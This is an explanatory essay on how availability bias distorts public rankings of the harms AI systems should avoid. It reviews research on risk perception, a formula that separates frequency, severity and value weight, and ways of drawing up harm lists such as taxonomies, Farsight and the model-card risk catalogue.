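# Reducing availability bias when people rank the harms AI systems should avoid

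## How availability distorts judgements of harm

Availability bias is a systematic error in judging how common or likely something is. People often judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. This leads to errors when those examples are a poor sample of what happens. When people rank the harms an AI system should avoid, for example, they can rank a harm higher just because it was in the news last week.

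Suppose a city council plans to put an AI assistant on its website and asks twelve residents to rank eight harms it should avoid. That week, the news is full of stories about a chatbot in another city that gave a woman's medical records to a stranger. Ten of the twelve residents put privacy leaks first. Wrong advice about housing benefit, which could cost tenants money every week and would rarely make the news, comes seventh.

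The council has run an elicitation, a planned procedure for getting judgements from people. The rank a resident gives a harm is its harm priority. The leak in the other city is an incident, a recorded event in which someone says an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Coverage of it made leaks salient, meaning that they drew strong attention, as harms do when they are vivid, recent or widely reported. The residents did not have a base rate, which is how often a harm occurs in a defined population over a defined period, such as leaks per year among users of council chatbots.

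Their ranking may still be partly right. A resident might think a leaked medical record is worse than a month's lost benefit, and the council wanted to hear such views. The news story is also some evidence that leaks happen. Only the part of the ranking that comes from salience, rather than the residents' evidence or values, is distortion. Roughly, this part would fade as the coverage faded, even if no one learned anything new or changed their mind about what matters.

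### Ease of recall and number of examples

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people estimate the frequency of a class or the probability of an event by how easily instances come to mind. Their 1974 paper gives the example of someone who judges the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among acquaintances. The person cannot observe the true rate, so they use ease of recall instead.

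In experiments with 877 participants, Tversky and Kahneman found that availability generally rises with real frequency, which makes it a useful shortcut for judging how common something is. But availability is also affected by things unrelated to frequency, such as fame. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or the reverse. Most of those asked whether the list had more women or more men chose the sex with the famous names, which was the smaller group.

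Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) pointed out in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* that the original account of availability fits two different processes. People might judge by how many examples they recall or by how easy recall feels. The two usually agree, but Schwarz and colleagues separated them in a 1991 experiment, which Efendić (2021) recounts in *How do People Judge Risk?* They asked people for either six or twelve examples of their own assertiveness, and those asked for twelve described themselves as less assertive. Twelve examples are better evidence of assertiveness than six, but the last few are hard to find, and people seem to have taken that difficulty as a sign that there was not much to remember.

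Wänke, Schwarz and Bless (1995), in *The availability heuristic revisited*, tested whether people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. They gave 28 undergraduates an irrelevant feature of the setting to credit or blame for their ease of recall. Students who believed it helped them remember gave the lowest frequency estimates, and those who believed it hindered them gave the highest. This pattern makes sense if people treat ease as evidence of frequency. They discount ease that has an outside cause, and infer that examples must be plentiful if they come to mind despite an obstacle. The sample is tiny, but the design separates the feeling of ease from the content of what people recalled. If a facilitator asks for ten examples of privacy leaks before a ranking, a participant who gets stuck at four may therefore conclude that leaks are rare.

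### Judging causes of death

The best-known study of availability and harm, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), used 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. The causes ranged from smallpox, which had killed no one in the United States since 1949, to heart disease. The participants were 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a group the researchers regarded as among the best-informed citizens in town. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was. The researchers compared the answers with official mortality statistics.

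The students picked the more frequent cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were generally right when one cause was at least twice as frequent as the other, and did poorly when the difference was smaller. Still, the students badly misjudged some pairs, as these answers show. The last column gives the geometric mean, an average that limits the effect of a few very large answers.

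| More frequent cause | Compared with | True ratio | Students who chose correctly | Students' average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 to 1 | 20% | Accidents 25 times as frequent |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 20.9 to 1 | 42% | Tornadoes 2.8 times as frequent |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 to 1 | 37% | Botulism 3.3 times as frequent |
| Motor vehicle accidents | Diabetes | 1.42 to 1 | 99% | Motor accidents 356 times as frequent |

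In another experiment, 74 people directly estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. The researchers gave them one true figure as a yardstick, either 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 from electrocution. The estimates showed two separate biases.

What Lichtenstein and colleagues call the primary bias is a squeeze towards the middle: people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Among participants who had the motor vehicle figure, the changeover came at about 800 deaths a year. The secondary bias is what remains once one allows for the squeeze. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts the average estimate from the true frequency, then measured how far each cause lay from it:

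secondary bias = log(average estimate) − log(estimate the curve predicts)

A positive value means that people overestimated a cause relative to others about as common. Participants in the motor vehicle group estimated homicide deaths at 2.1 times the predicted value and diabetes deaths at about a third of the predicted value. They put homicide at 8,441 deaths a year, when the true figure was 18,860, and diabetes at 2,138, when the true figure was 38,950.

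These errors were systematic. The secondary biases of the two yardstick groups correlated at 0.91, and in the paired comparisons those of the students and the League members correlated at 0.90. Averaging over more people does not remove a bias they share, and it makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

To find where the errors came from, the researchers examined 184 days of the local newspaper. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, yet the newspaper reported homicide deaths 9.6 times as often and gave them 15 times the space. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The number of deaths reported from a cause correlated with the secondary bias at 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups. These correlations do not prove that the coverage caused the errors, and Lichtenstein and colleagues also considered other explanations. For instance, young people see more car crashes than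 strokes, and a disease such as asthma may look harmless because most people who have it survive.

Lichtenstein and colleagues then tried warning people about the bias. Thirty students read that publicity, memorability and ease of imagining can mislead, and were told not to let these factors bias their answers, before judging 31 pairs. Another 22 judged the same pairs without the warning. The warned students were the most accurate group on 10 pairs, the unwarned students on 12, and the participants from the first experiment on 9. In a second attempt, the researchers showed students 19 pairs that earlier participants had seriously misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked for better ones. One group also received an explanation of the likely sources of error, with worked examples. On average, 53.8% of that group moved closer to the truth on a pair, compared with 52.4% of the group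 without the explanation. People who know that the news exaggerates still don't know by how much, or for which causes. The researchers concluded that it may be necessary to restructure the task itself.

### How far the news is to blame

Textbooks have concluded from this study that the media exaggerate dramatic risks and that people therefore do too. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested both claims. He sorted the causes of death into dramatic and undramatic ones, and compared each cause's rank in the media and in people's judgements with its rank in the mortality statistics. He used the 1978 data and two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both media coverage and people's judgements.

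Pachur found that the media over-represented dramatic risks in all three datasets, though the evidence from the German one was weak under one of his two ways of measuring drama. People's judgements did not consistently show a difference between dramatic and undramatic risks. He tested for one using Bayes factors, which give how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than its rival. The factor was about 8 to 1 in favour of a difference in the 1978 data, but nearly 5 to 1 against in each of the later studies and about 7 to 1 against when he combined all three. Evidence from eight more datasets, which contained judgements but no media measure, also leaned against a difference but was inconclusive, and one of the two analyses still found a small effect of drama.

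Comparing ranks misses errors that leave the order unchanged, but a harm ranking consists of that order. So the claim that news coverage distorts people's sense of how often things happen is weaker than its reputation. Pachur suggests that people partly discount examples they know only from the media. He leaves open the possibility that coverage changes what people worry about or how risky a technology feels to them. Either effect could change a harm's priority without changing anyone's estimate of its frequency.

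### When recall is a good guide

If people do not simply echo the news, what do they go by? Hertwig and colleagues set four candidate processes against people's judgements:

- People count the cases they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances ("availability by recall").
- They go by how fluently the name of a risk registers, which depends on how often they have met the word. The researchers used mentions in print as a proxy.
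- They keep a roughly accurate running tally, but noise in memory pulls their estimates towards the average.
- They judge a risk by the typical frequency of its category, such as diseases or natural hazards.

The researchers tested these models on the causes of death from the 1978 study, on types of cancer and on infectious diseases. Recall from one's own social circle and the noisy tally fitted best, and almost equally well. Even if it did not favour vivid cases, a noisy tally would produce the primary bias, overestimating rare causes and underestimating common ones. The primary bias is therefore weak evidence that vivid cases have misled people. Paying participants for accuracy did not make them more accurate.

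Recall from one's own circle is also a fairly good guide to which risks kill more people. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) compared it with affect, the feelings a risk arouses, particularly dread. In the first study, 33 Swiss students judged all 276 pairs of 24 cancers, rated each cancer on characteristics linked to dread, and reported how many deaths from it they could recall in their social network. Where both cues pointed to an answer, recall predicted 74% of the students' choices about which cancer killed more people, and dread predicted 54%. Recall also matched the true death rates in a little over 71% of the pairs where it pointed to an answer, while dread did no better than chance. A second study, with 85 students and the 1978 causes of death, again favoured recall, by 81.5% to 76.7%. Cases remembered from news, novels and films added almost nothing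 once the researchers accounted for personal experience and affect.

The result was different when students said how much public money the government should spend to prevent one death from each cause. Dread then predicted their answers about as well as recall did. Asking which harms an AI system should avoid is surely closer to the spending question than to a question about death tolls, so feelings can influence the answers even when people have a fair idea of how often each harm occurs.

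People also often can't recall enough cases to compare two harms. In the cancer study, recall could separate only a quarter of the pairs, because students often knew of no deaths, or the same number, from both diseases. The participants were mostly young women at one university, and older people would presumably know of more deaths. People probably know of even fewer cases of harm from AI. Few know someone whom a chatbot has harmed, and a person refused a loan by an automated system may never find out that the system was involved. In the second study, about a third of participants were best described as consulting personal experience first and turning to dread when that didn't settle the comparison. If the same is true of AI, people will rely on dread to rank the harms they know least about first-hand.

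These were correlations, and Efendić tried to manipulate both cues in an experiment with 143 Americans and 11 causes of death. Before each judgement, participants had to write down either two or eight deaths from that cause in their social network, or a zero if they could think of none. For some causes, chosen at random for each participant, they also saw an upsetting picture. Asking for eight deaths instead of two raised the median estimate of yearly deaths from 25,000 to 30,000, and the median amount of public money they thought worth spending to save one person from 40,000 to 50,000. The pictures had no detectable effect on either.

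That comparison supports only limited conclusions. The pictures shifted people's reported feelings by about one point on a 100-point scale, so it was a weak test of affect, and participants wrote zero in 62.5% of cases. It is also unclear why asking for more examples raised the estimates here but lowered them in the assertiveness experiment. The option of writing zero may have spared people the struggle to find examples that makes a thing seem rare, or a request for eight may have suggested that eight was a reasonable number to expect. Either way, the number of examples an organiser asks for can change the answers by itself, and in Efendić's data it did so without making them more accurate.

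### Existential-risk headlines and immediate harms

People often complain that dramatic talk of human extinction from AI draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. If salient risks crowd out others, the effect should appear here. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

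In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and in the third they rated all three. The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

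Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady. In the first study, participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms rose by 0.18 points, whereas crowding out would have lowered them. The third study found a smaller rise that was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The second study did find some sign of distraction, as the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. The third study, with 4,800 new participants, found no such drop. Its participants also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

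So organisers of an elicitation cannot assume that a salient harm makes people care less about other harms. Hoes cautiously says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines in a single sitting is also much weaker exposure than weeks of coverage of one shocking incident. Public concern is only part of the dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

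A ranking can also make people seem less worried about a harm when they are not. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in their first two studies, but they based their test of distraction on ratings, where worry about one harm can rise without lowering the score of another. When privacy leaks move from fifth to first in a ranking, four other harms drop a place even if nobody has become less worried about them. The council's residents might put wrong benefit advice seventh after the leak even if they care about it as much as before. If they also rated each harm separately, the council could tell whether they had become less concerned about a harm or had only ranked it lower.

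## Separating how often, how bad and how much it matters

The question "Which harm matters most?" combines three others: how often a harm occurs, how bad each case is, and how much weight a person's values give it. Three of the council's residents might therefore put privacy leaks first for different reasons. One thinks leaks happen every week. Another thinks they are rare, but that a leaked medical record can ruin someone's life. The third has no strong view on either point, but thinks the council owes people special care because they have to hand over their records to get help.

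A base rate measures only how often a harm happens. If the council tells the residents that chatbots like its own leak about one record a year, the resident who expected a leak every week has a reason to change her ranking, but the other two residents don't. Other evidence, such as how much time victims of a leak spend dealing with fraud, can improve judgements of severity. No record of incidents can settle how much special care a council owes people.

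### A formula for priority

A simple formula keeps the three answers apart:

priority = number of cases × severity per case × value weight

The number of cases is how many times a harm occurs in a defined population over a defined period. The population and period should be the same for every harm on the list. The organiser also has to decide what counts as one case. A leak of 10,000 records could count as one case or 10,000, as long as the severity score refers to the same unit.

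Severity per case is how much damage an average case does to the people it affects. The formula needs a scale with meaningful ratios, so if losing a month's housing benefit scores 1, a harm that scores 10 must be as bad as ten such losses. An ordinary rating from 1 to 5 won't work, because someone who gives a death 5 and a delayed payment 1 doesn't mean that the death is only five times as bad.

The value weight is how much more or less a harm matters to the person than its frequency and severity alone would imply. A weight of 1 makes no difference. Someone who thinks a harm matters twice as much because it falls mainly on disabled tenants would give it a weight of 2. A consideration that applies equally to all the harms does not affect their ranking, because doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged.

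If every weight is 1, the formula comes close to the usual technical definition of risk, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. Kasperson et al. (1988) pointed out that this definition assumes society should be indifferent between a rare, severe harm and a common, mild one with the same expected damage. Most people have a broader idea of risk, which includes, for example, whether the people exposed to it had a choice. An organiser who leaves out value weights is therefore still making a value judgement, because leaving them out amounts to setting them all at 1.

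Because the formula multiplies, enough small losses will always outweigh one death. People who believe that no number of small losses can outweigh a death need a separate rule, such as ranking every fatal harm above every non-fatal one.

### How an error and a value can give the same ranking

Suppose a national benefits service uses an AI assistant that causes two kinds of harm. Harm A, advice that leaves someone with a lasting injury, happens 5 times a year and has a severity of 1,000. Harm B, a mistake that costs a tenant about three days' benefit, happens 200,000 times a year and has a severity of 0.1. These figures are invented.

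| Situation | Priority of A | Priority of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counts, no extra weight | 5 × 1,000 × 1 = 5,000 | 200,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 20,000 | B |
| Tenfold overestimate of A's frequency | 50 × 1,000 × 1 = 50,000 | 20,000 | A |
| Correct counts, value weight of 5 on A | 5 × 1,000 × 5 = 25,000 | 20,000 | A |

Someone who has seen a lot of news about one injury, A, might think it happens 50 times a year and rank it first, then rank B first after learning the correct count. Someone else knows that A happens only 5 times a year, but gives it a weight of 5 because she thinks a public service has a special duty not to injure people who come to it for help. She also ranks A first, but she has made no error that a base rate could correct. An organiser who collects only rankings can't tell these two people apart.

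With the correct counts, B's priority is four times A's. A therefore comes first if a person overestimates its frequency more than fourfold or gives it a weight above 4. A threefold overestimate doesn't change the order. Underestimating B can also put A first, if the person thinks B happens fewer than 50,000 times a year. If the primary bias that Lichtenstein and colleagues found extends to harms from AI, people will tend to overestimate A, which is rare, and underestimate B, which is common.

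News coverage can also distort severity. If the injury in the news was five times as bad as the average one, a person who takes it as typical will score A at 5,000 per case. This gives A a priority of 25,000, as the value weight of 5 did, but here the cause is a factual mistake. To correct it, this person needs to know what an ordinary case is like, not how often A happens.

### Whether dread is an error or a value

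People often prioritise harms that they dread, that the victims did not choose, or that fall unfairly on some groups. Researchers disagree about whether these reactions are mistakes. Slovic found that dread helps explain how dangerous people think an activity is. His research also suggested that feelings and politics influence scientists' judgements of risk in much the same way as the public's, so an organiser can't assume that experts' answers are free of either influence.

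The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more emphasis on error. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give its probability much less weight than they should, though he does not claim that they ignore it altogether. Paying $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900 might just be caution, but a person who would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss is making an error, since the expected loss has fallen from 90 cents to less than one cent. Sunstein makes an exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability, where it may be sensible to focus on the worst outcome.

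In the example, a person would show probability neglect if they gave A the same priority whatever its frequency. Suppose they put it at 50,000 when they believe there are 50 cases a year, and keep it there when they learn that there are 5. Their implied value weight has risen from 1 to 10, which cancels the correction. A special duty to avoid injuries seems unlikely to become ten times as strong because fewer of them happen. The person is probably reacting to the thought of the injury and ignoring how often it happens.

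People will pay more to avoid deaths that are especially dreaded, uncontrollable, involuntary or unfairly distributed. In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) argued that some of this extra concern is justified and some comes from selective attention and confusion. Few deaths are entirely uncontrollable or involuntary, he said, and the real question is how much it would cost to prevent them. He thought three kinds of death deserve special attention: those that place heavy burdens on other people, those that follow unusual suffering, and those that raise problems of fair distribution.

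In the formula, suffering and burdens on other people belong in the severity score, and fairness belongs in the value weight. A person who gives A a weight of 5 because the injuries are painful may be counting the pain twice, if the severity of 1,000 already includes it. If someone gives A extra weight because its victims didn't choose the risk, the organiser can point out that the tenants who lost benefit didn't choose theirs either. If the person accepts that the two groups had equally little choice, the victims' lack of choice is no reason to put A above B.

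Sunstein's strongest opponent was the legal scholar Dan Kahan, working with Slovic and others. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Sunstein blamed public conflict over risk on people's reliance on quick, intuitive thinking in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), and wanted to move as much power over risk regulation as possible to expert agencies insulated from politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that people's views of risk express their cultural values. Kahan and Slovic (2006) added in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing those views as failures of reasoning.

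Kahan argued in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* that emotions help people perceive what is at stake for the things they value, as grief does when they lose someone they love. He used this idea to reinterpret much of the evidence for bias, including the influence of vivid news. After a school shooting, he argued, people with egalitarian or communitarian values notice the dead children and become more worried about guns, while people with hierarchical or individualist values notice that the law stopped staff from bringing guns to school and become more worried about gun control. If vividness alone were responsible, the same story should affect everyone the same way.

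Kahan also described a nanotechnology experiment that he, Slovic and three colleagues designed to distinguish between the two theories. About 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings had a larger influence on participants who already knew something about the technology, and on those who received information before giving their views. If emotion only stood in for missing information, it should have influenced these groups less.

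Kahan said this result was not conclusive. People may have interpreted the information to suit their first reaction, a bias that would produce the same pattern. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that participants will stop relying on their feelings once an organiser gives them enough facts.

In the benefits service, Kahan's argument clearly supports accepting the weight of 5 that one person gives A. An organiser who corrects the count and then announces that B "really" comes first has replaced that person's values with their own. His argument also makes it harder to test for probability neglect. In one survey he cites, 87% of those who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding people from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. Someone might similarly believe that a public service must never cause a lasting injury, whether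 it happens 5 times a year or 50. That person disregards the number because of an absolute rule, not by mistake. The formula cannot express such a rule, so the organiser should ask about it.

The argument less clearly protects the person who thinks A happens 50 times a year. Kahan suggests that when people state beliefs about a risk, they may partly be expressing what they think of the activity. If so, "50 a year" could mean "this is unacceptable". But the service still has 5 cases, and anyone planning staff or compensation needs the right figure. The organiser can tell the person the correct count and ask them to rank the harms again. If they move A down, the wrong count was affecting their ranking. If they keep it first, they can explain why, and their reason becomes a value weight or a rule that other people can examine.

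Dread is a poor guide to frequency, as the Swiss cancer study showed, so it is a mistake to conclude that a harm must be common because it is frightening. It may not be a mistake to give a harm more attention because people live in fear of it, since living in fear is itself a harm. Sunstein's criticism is most convincing when dread changes people's estimates of how often a harm happens, and Kahan's is most convincing when dread changes how much they think it matters.

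### What counts as distortion

Nobody can observe salience affecting a person's ranking, so an organiser has to rely on two signs that they can check. The first is a wrong factual estimate, such as believing that A happens 50 times a year or that the worst reported injury is typical. Something other than salience may have caused the error, but the remedy is better evidence either way.

The other sign is a ranking that changes with details the person agrees are irrelevant. A resident might rank leaks first when the story she reads names the victim, and fourth when it doesn't. If she agrees that the name should make no difference, the change is a distortion by her own standards, even if her estimates of frequency are accurate. But if the story mentions that the victim was a child, and she thinks harm to children is worse, the change reflects her values. Since a person can hardly read the same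 story afresh twice, organisers usually have to test for such effects by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups.

This criterion lets each person decide what is relevant, so it cannot show that their values are good. Kahan gives the example of patients who fear catching HIV from a surgeon but calmly accept much larger risks from the operation. He suggests that this fear may express condemnation of people they associate with AIDS. Others can object to such a value on moral grounds, but base rates cannot settle that objection. A council may also have legal reasons not to act on the value.

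People may also invent a reason to keep their original ranking after they see the counts. Someone who learns that harm A happens only 5 times a year might then give it a value weight of 10, which keeps it in first place. This is easier to spot if people have to give their weights before they see the counts. They can still change a weight later, but they then have to explain why the lower count changed their view of how much the harm matters.

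### One overall ranking or separate questions

A single ranking is quick and lets people consider anything that matters to them, including rules that the formula can't express. But when a resident puts A first, the organiser can't tell whether to give her a base rate, describe a typical case or accept her answer.

With separate questions, the organiser can correct a wrong count without changing the other answers. The person who thought A happened 50 times a year keeps their severity scores and weights, and the formula then puts B first. But participants have to give numbers that few people have thought about, and their errors multiply. Someone who overestimates A's frequency, severity and weight by a factor of two makes its priority eight times as high as it should be. A shared severity scale with described examples, like those some expert panels use, can make the scores easier to give and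 compare.

People may not judge frequency, severity and importance independently, even when asked about each one separately. Slovic and a colleague found that people who think an activity has large benefits tend to think its risks are small, and the reverse, which suggests that one overall feeling can shape both answers. A resident's dread of A may similarly lead them to rate it as frequent, severe and specially important. Taking the number of cases from records, where they exist, keeps that dread from affecting the frequency figure. Some participants may also object to the exercise because, as Kahan notes, judging a risk by calculation can offend the values that make people care about it.

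The organiser can reduce these problems by asking participants for an overall ranking of the harms first, then for severity scores and value weights. Participants then see the order that the formula produces with the best available counts. Suppose a resident ranked A first, but her severity scores match those in the example and her weights are all 1, so the formula puts B first. To keep A on top, she would need to give A a weight above 4, change a severity score or add a rule such as "no lasting injuries". If none of these seems right to her, she can move A down.

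## Drawing up the list of harms

The council's residents ranked eight harms that someone else had chosen. If the list had omitted scammers who pose as the council's assistant, few residents would have noticed, and ranking the listed harms carefully would not have corrected the omission. The list has to come first because people give too little weight to whatever it leaves out.

### What people miss in an incomplete list

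Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group saw the whole tree. Two other groups saw trees with three branches missing, and the instructions warned them that the branches probably didn't cover everything.

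People who noticed that failures were missing from the tree should have counted them under "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports what people did instead, along with a later test on professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience. The correct figure for "other" in the table comes from students or mechanics who saw the whole tree.

| Group | Missing branches | Correct share for "other" | Share people gave it |
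|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People mostly assigned the missing failures to the branches they could see. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of harms might similarly make an AI system look safer.

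Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing failures into "other" while the students with the same tree moved only 16%, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still didn't adjust enough. So expertise helps, but an organiser can't count on experts to make up for what a list leaves out.

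Some participants may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. Residents will probably trust the council's list in the same way, so this explanation doesn't solve the council's problem.

### How splitting a harm changes its share

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Adding more detail to the branches had only small effects.

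Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered an explanation for effects like this. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If A and B are descriptions of two rival possibilities, then:

judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

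Support is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. A broad category usually gets less support than its named parts combined. People think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. The longer description can remind them of causes they had forgotten, and it makes the ones they remembered stand out more.

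People might also take the mention of a part as a hint that it is common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to treat that digit as a hint, yet the average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

The effect is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities, so asking "how many cases in 100?" may reduce it. But the people who saw the incomplete fault trees answered in that form and still made large errors.

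Suppose the council asks residents to divide 100 votes among four harms. It then splits one of them, privacy leaks, into three items: showing a record to a stranger, keeping conversations too long and passing data to other companies. In this example, each harm's share of the votes matches its share of the total support.

| Harm | Support before | Votes before | Support after | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
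| Privacy leaks | 4 | 40 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 50 (about 17 per line) |
| Wrong benefit advice | 3 | 30 | 3 | 25 |
| Offensive replies | 2 | 20 | 2 | 17 |
| Outages | 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

Leaks gain 10 votes in total, even though nothing about them has changed. But if the council compares single lines, leaks lose first place to wrong benefit advice, which has 25 votes against 17 for each kind of leak. If each resident had only one vote, splitting leaks into three lines could lower their rank even with the same support, because their supporters would be divided among the lines. Whoever writes the list can therefore change which harm ranks first without meaning to.

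### Four ways to make a list

The simplest method is free recall, in which participants name whatever harms they can think of. It can bring in harms that no organiser would know about, such as tenants regularly misreading a letter and then asking the assistant to explain it. But it is also the method most exposed to availability bias. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked 42 Google employees to list harms from an AI tool that shortens emails. Most started from ways the software could fail, rather than from the people who might use it. One participant later realised that they had begun from a very American point of view and hadn't thought of a government using such a tool to monitor their phone.

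A fixed taxonomy can fill some of these gaps. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used these categories as the list for a survey of 272 experts. The entry "unequal performance across groups" would remind the council of residents who write in poor English. The council could safely drop the entry on weapon development.

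A taxonomy replaces the harms salient to participants with those salient to the people who write frameworks, and its subdomains vary in breadth. Half of the 24 subdomains belong to two domains, socioeconomic and environmental harm and AI system safety, while misinformation has two subdomains. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" is one subdomain but also covers blackmail, impersonation and humiliating sexual images. If support theory applies to votes on harms, an organiser who uses the 24 subdomains unchanged favours the domains with more subdomains.

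Organisers can also prompt people with past incidents or with suggestions from a language model. Wang and colleagues' tool, Farsight, does both. When someone writes instructions for an AI application, Farsight finds news articles about similar incidents, and a language model suggests possible uses of the application, whom each use might affect and how it might harm them.

In the experiment, participants first listed harms from the email tool without help. They then used one of three aids to list harms from a program that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. The aids were Farsight, a simpler version of it, and a written guide that combined a Microsoft worksheet with a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm. Fourteen participants used each aid.

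People named 2.4 more harms on their own after using Farsight than before, and 3.0 more after using the simpler version. Those who had used the guide named slightly fewer, perhaps because it had tired some of them. When 28 people's results were compared during use of the aids, both versions of Farsight also produced about four more harms than the guide, including harms that the language model wrote and participants merely kept.

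The extra harms did not appear to be more serious. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored all 989 harms without knowing which aid each came from, and found no significant difference in average likelihood or severity. But agreement between raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also tested people from one company, immediately after they had used the tool.

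Because Farsight shows incidents and suggestions together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the other features. Some working on a maths tutor complained that it showed them general articles about chatbots making things up. An incident is evidence that a harm can really happen. But showing incidents also draws attention back to harms that make the news, and a single shocking story could skew the whole list. Several short summaries of different kinds of incident are probably safer.

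The language model's suggestions led people to think about misuse, knock-on effects and people who never use the system. One participant saw suggestions that moderators might use the toxicity detector and that hate groups might use it to recruit. From these, the participant worked out that moderators could face death threats from groups they had censored. Other suggestions were far-fetched, such as scammers using the maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Participants disagreed about whether that was useful or silly.

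A specific, well-written scenario may also seem more likely than it is. Language models learn from what people have written, so they may favour harms that people already discuss a lot. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they did find that participants adopted the tool's way of sorting uses when they later worked alone. It therefore makes sense to collect people's own ideas before showing them a taxonomy, incidents or suggestions.

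### What developers and researchers overlook

An organiser might hope to avoid these problems by asking people who know AI well. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared risks recorded by two such groups, developers and researchers, with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The developers' risks came from 461,181 model cards, the pages on the model-sharing site Hugging Face where developers describe a model's uses and limits. The researchers' risks came from an earlier version of the MIT repository, which listed 967. The team sorted all the risks and incidents into the repository's seven domains, partly with a language model, before comparing them.

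Most of the model cards contained little or nothing about risk. Only 64,116 had a section on it, and 52,983 of those still had the text of the blank template. Just 9,668 described any risks, and many of these used wording copied from other cards.

Developers concentrated on bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and technical failures (37%). These domains made up 27% and 24% of recorded incidents. The other five were distributed as follows:

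| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents, including deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. These harms depend on what people choose to do with a model, which is hard to predict from the model itself. One developer had warned only that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which is too vague to suggest fraud.

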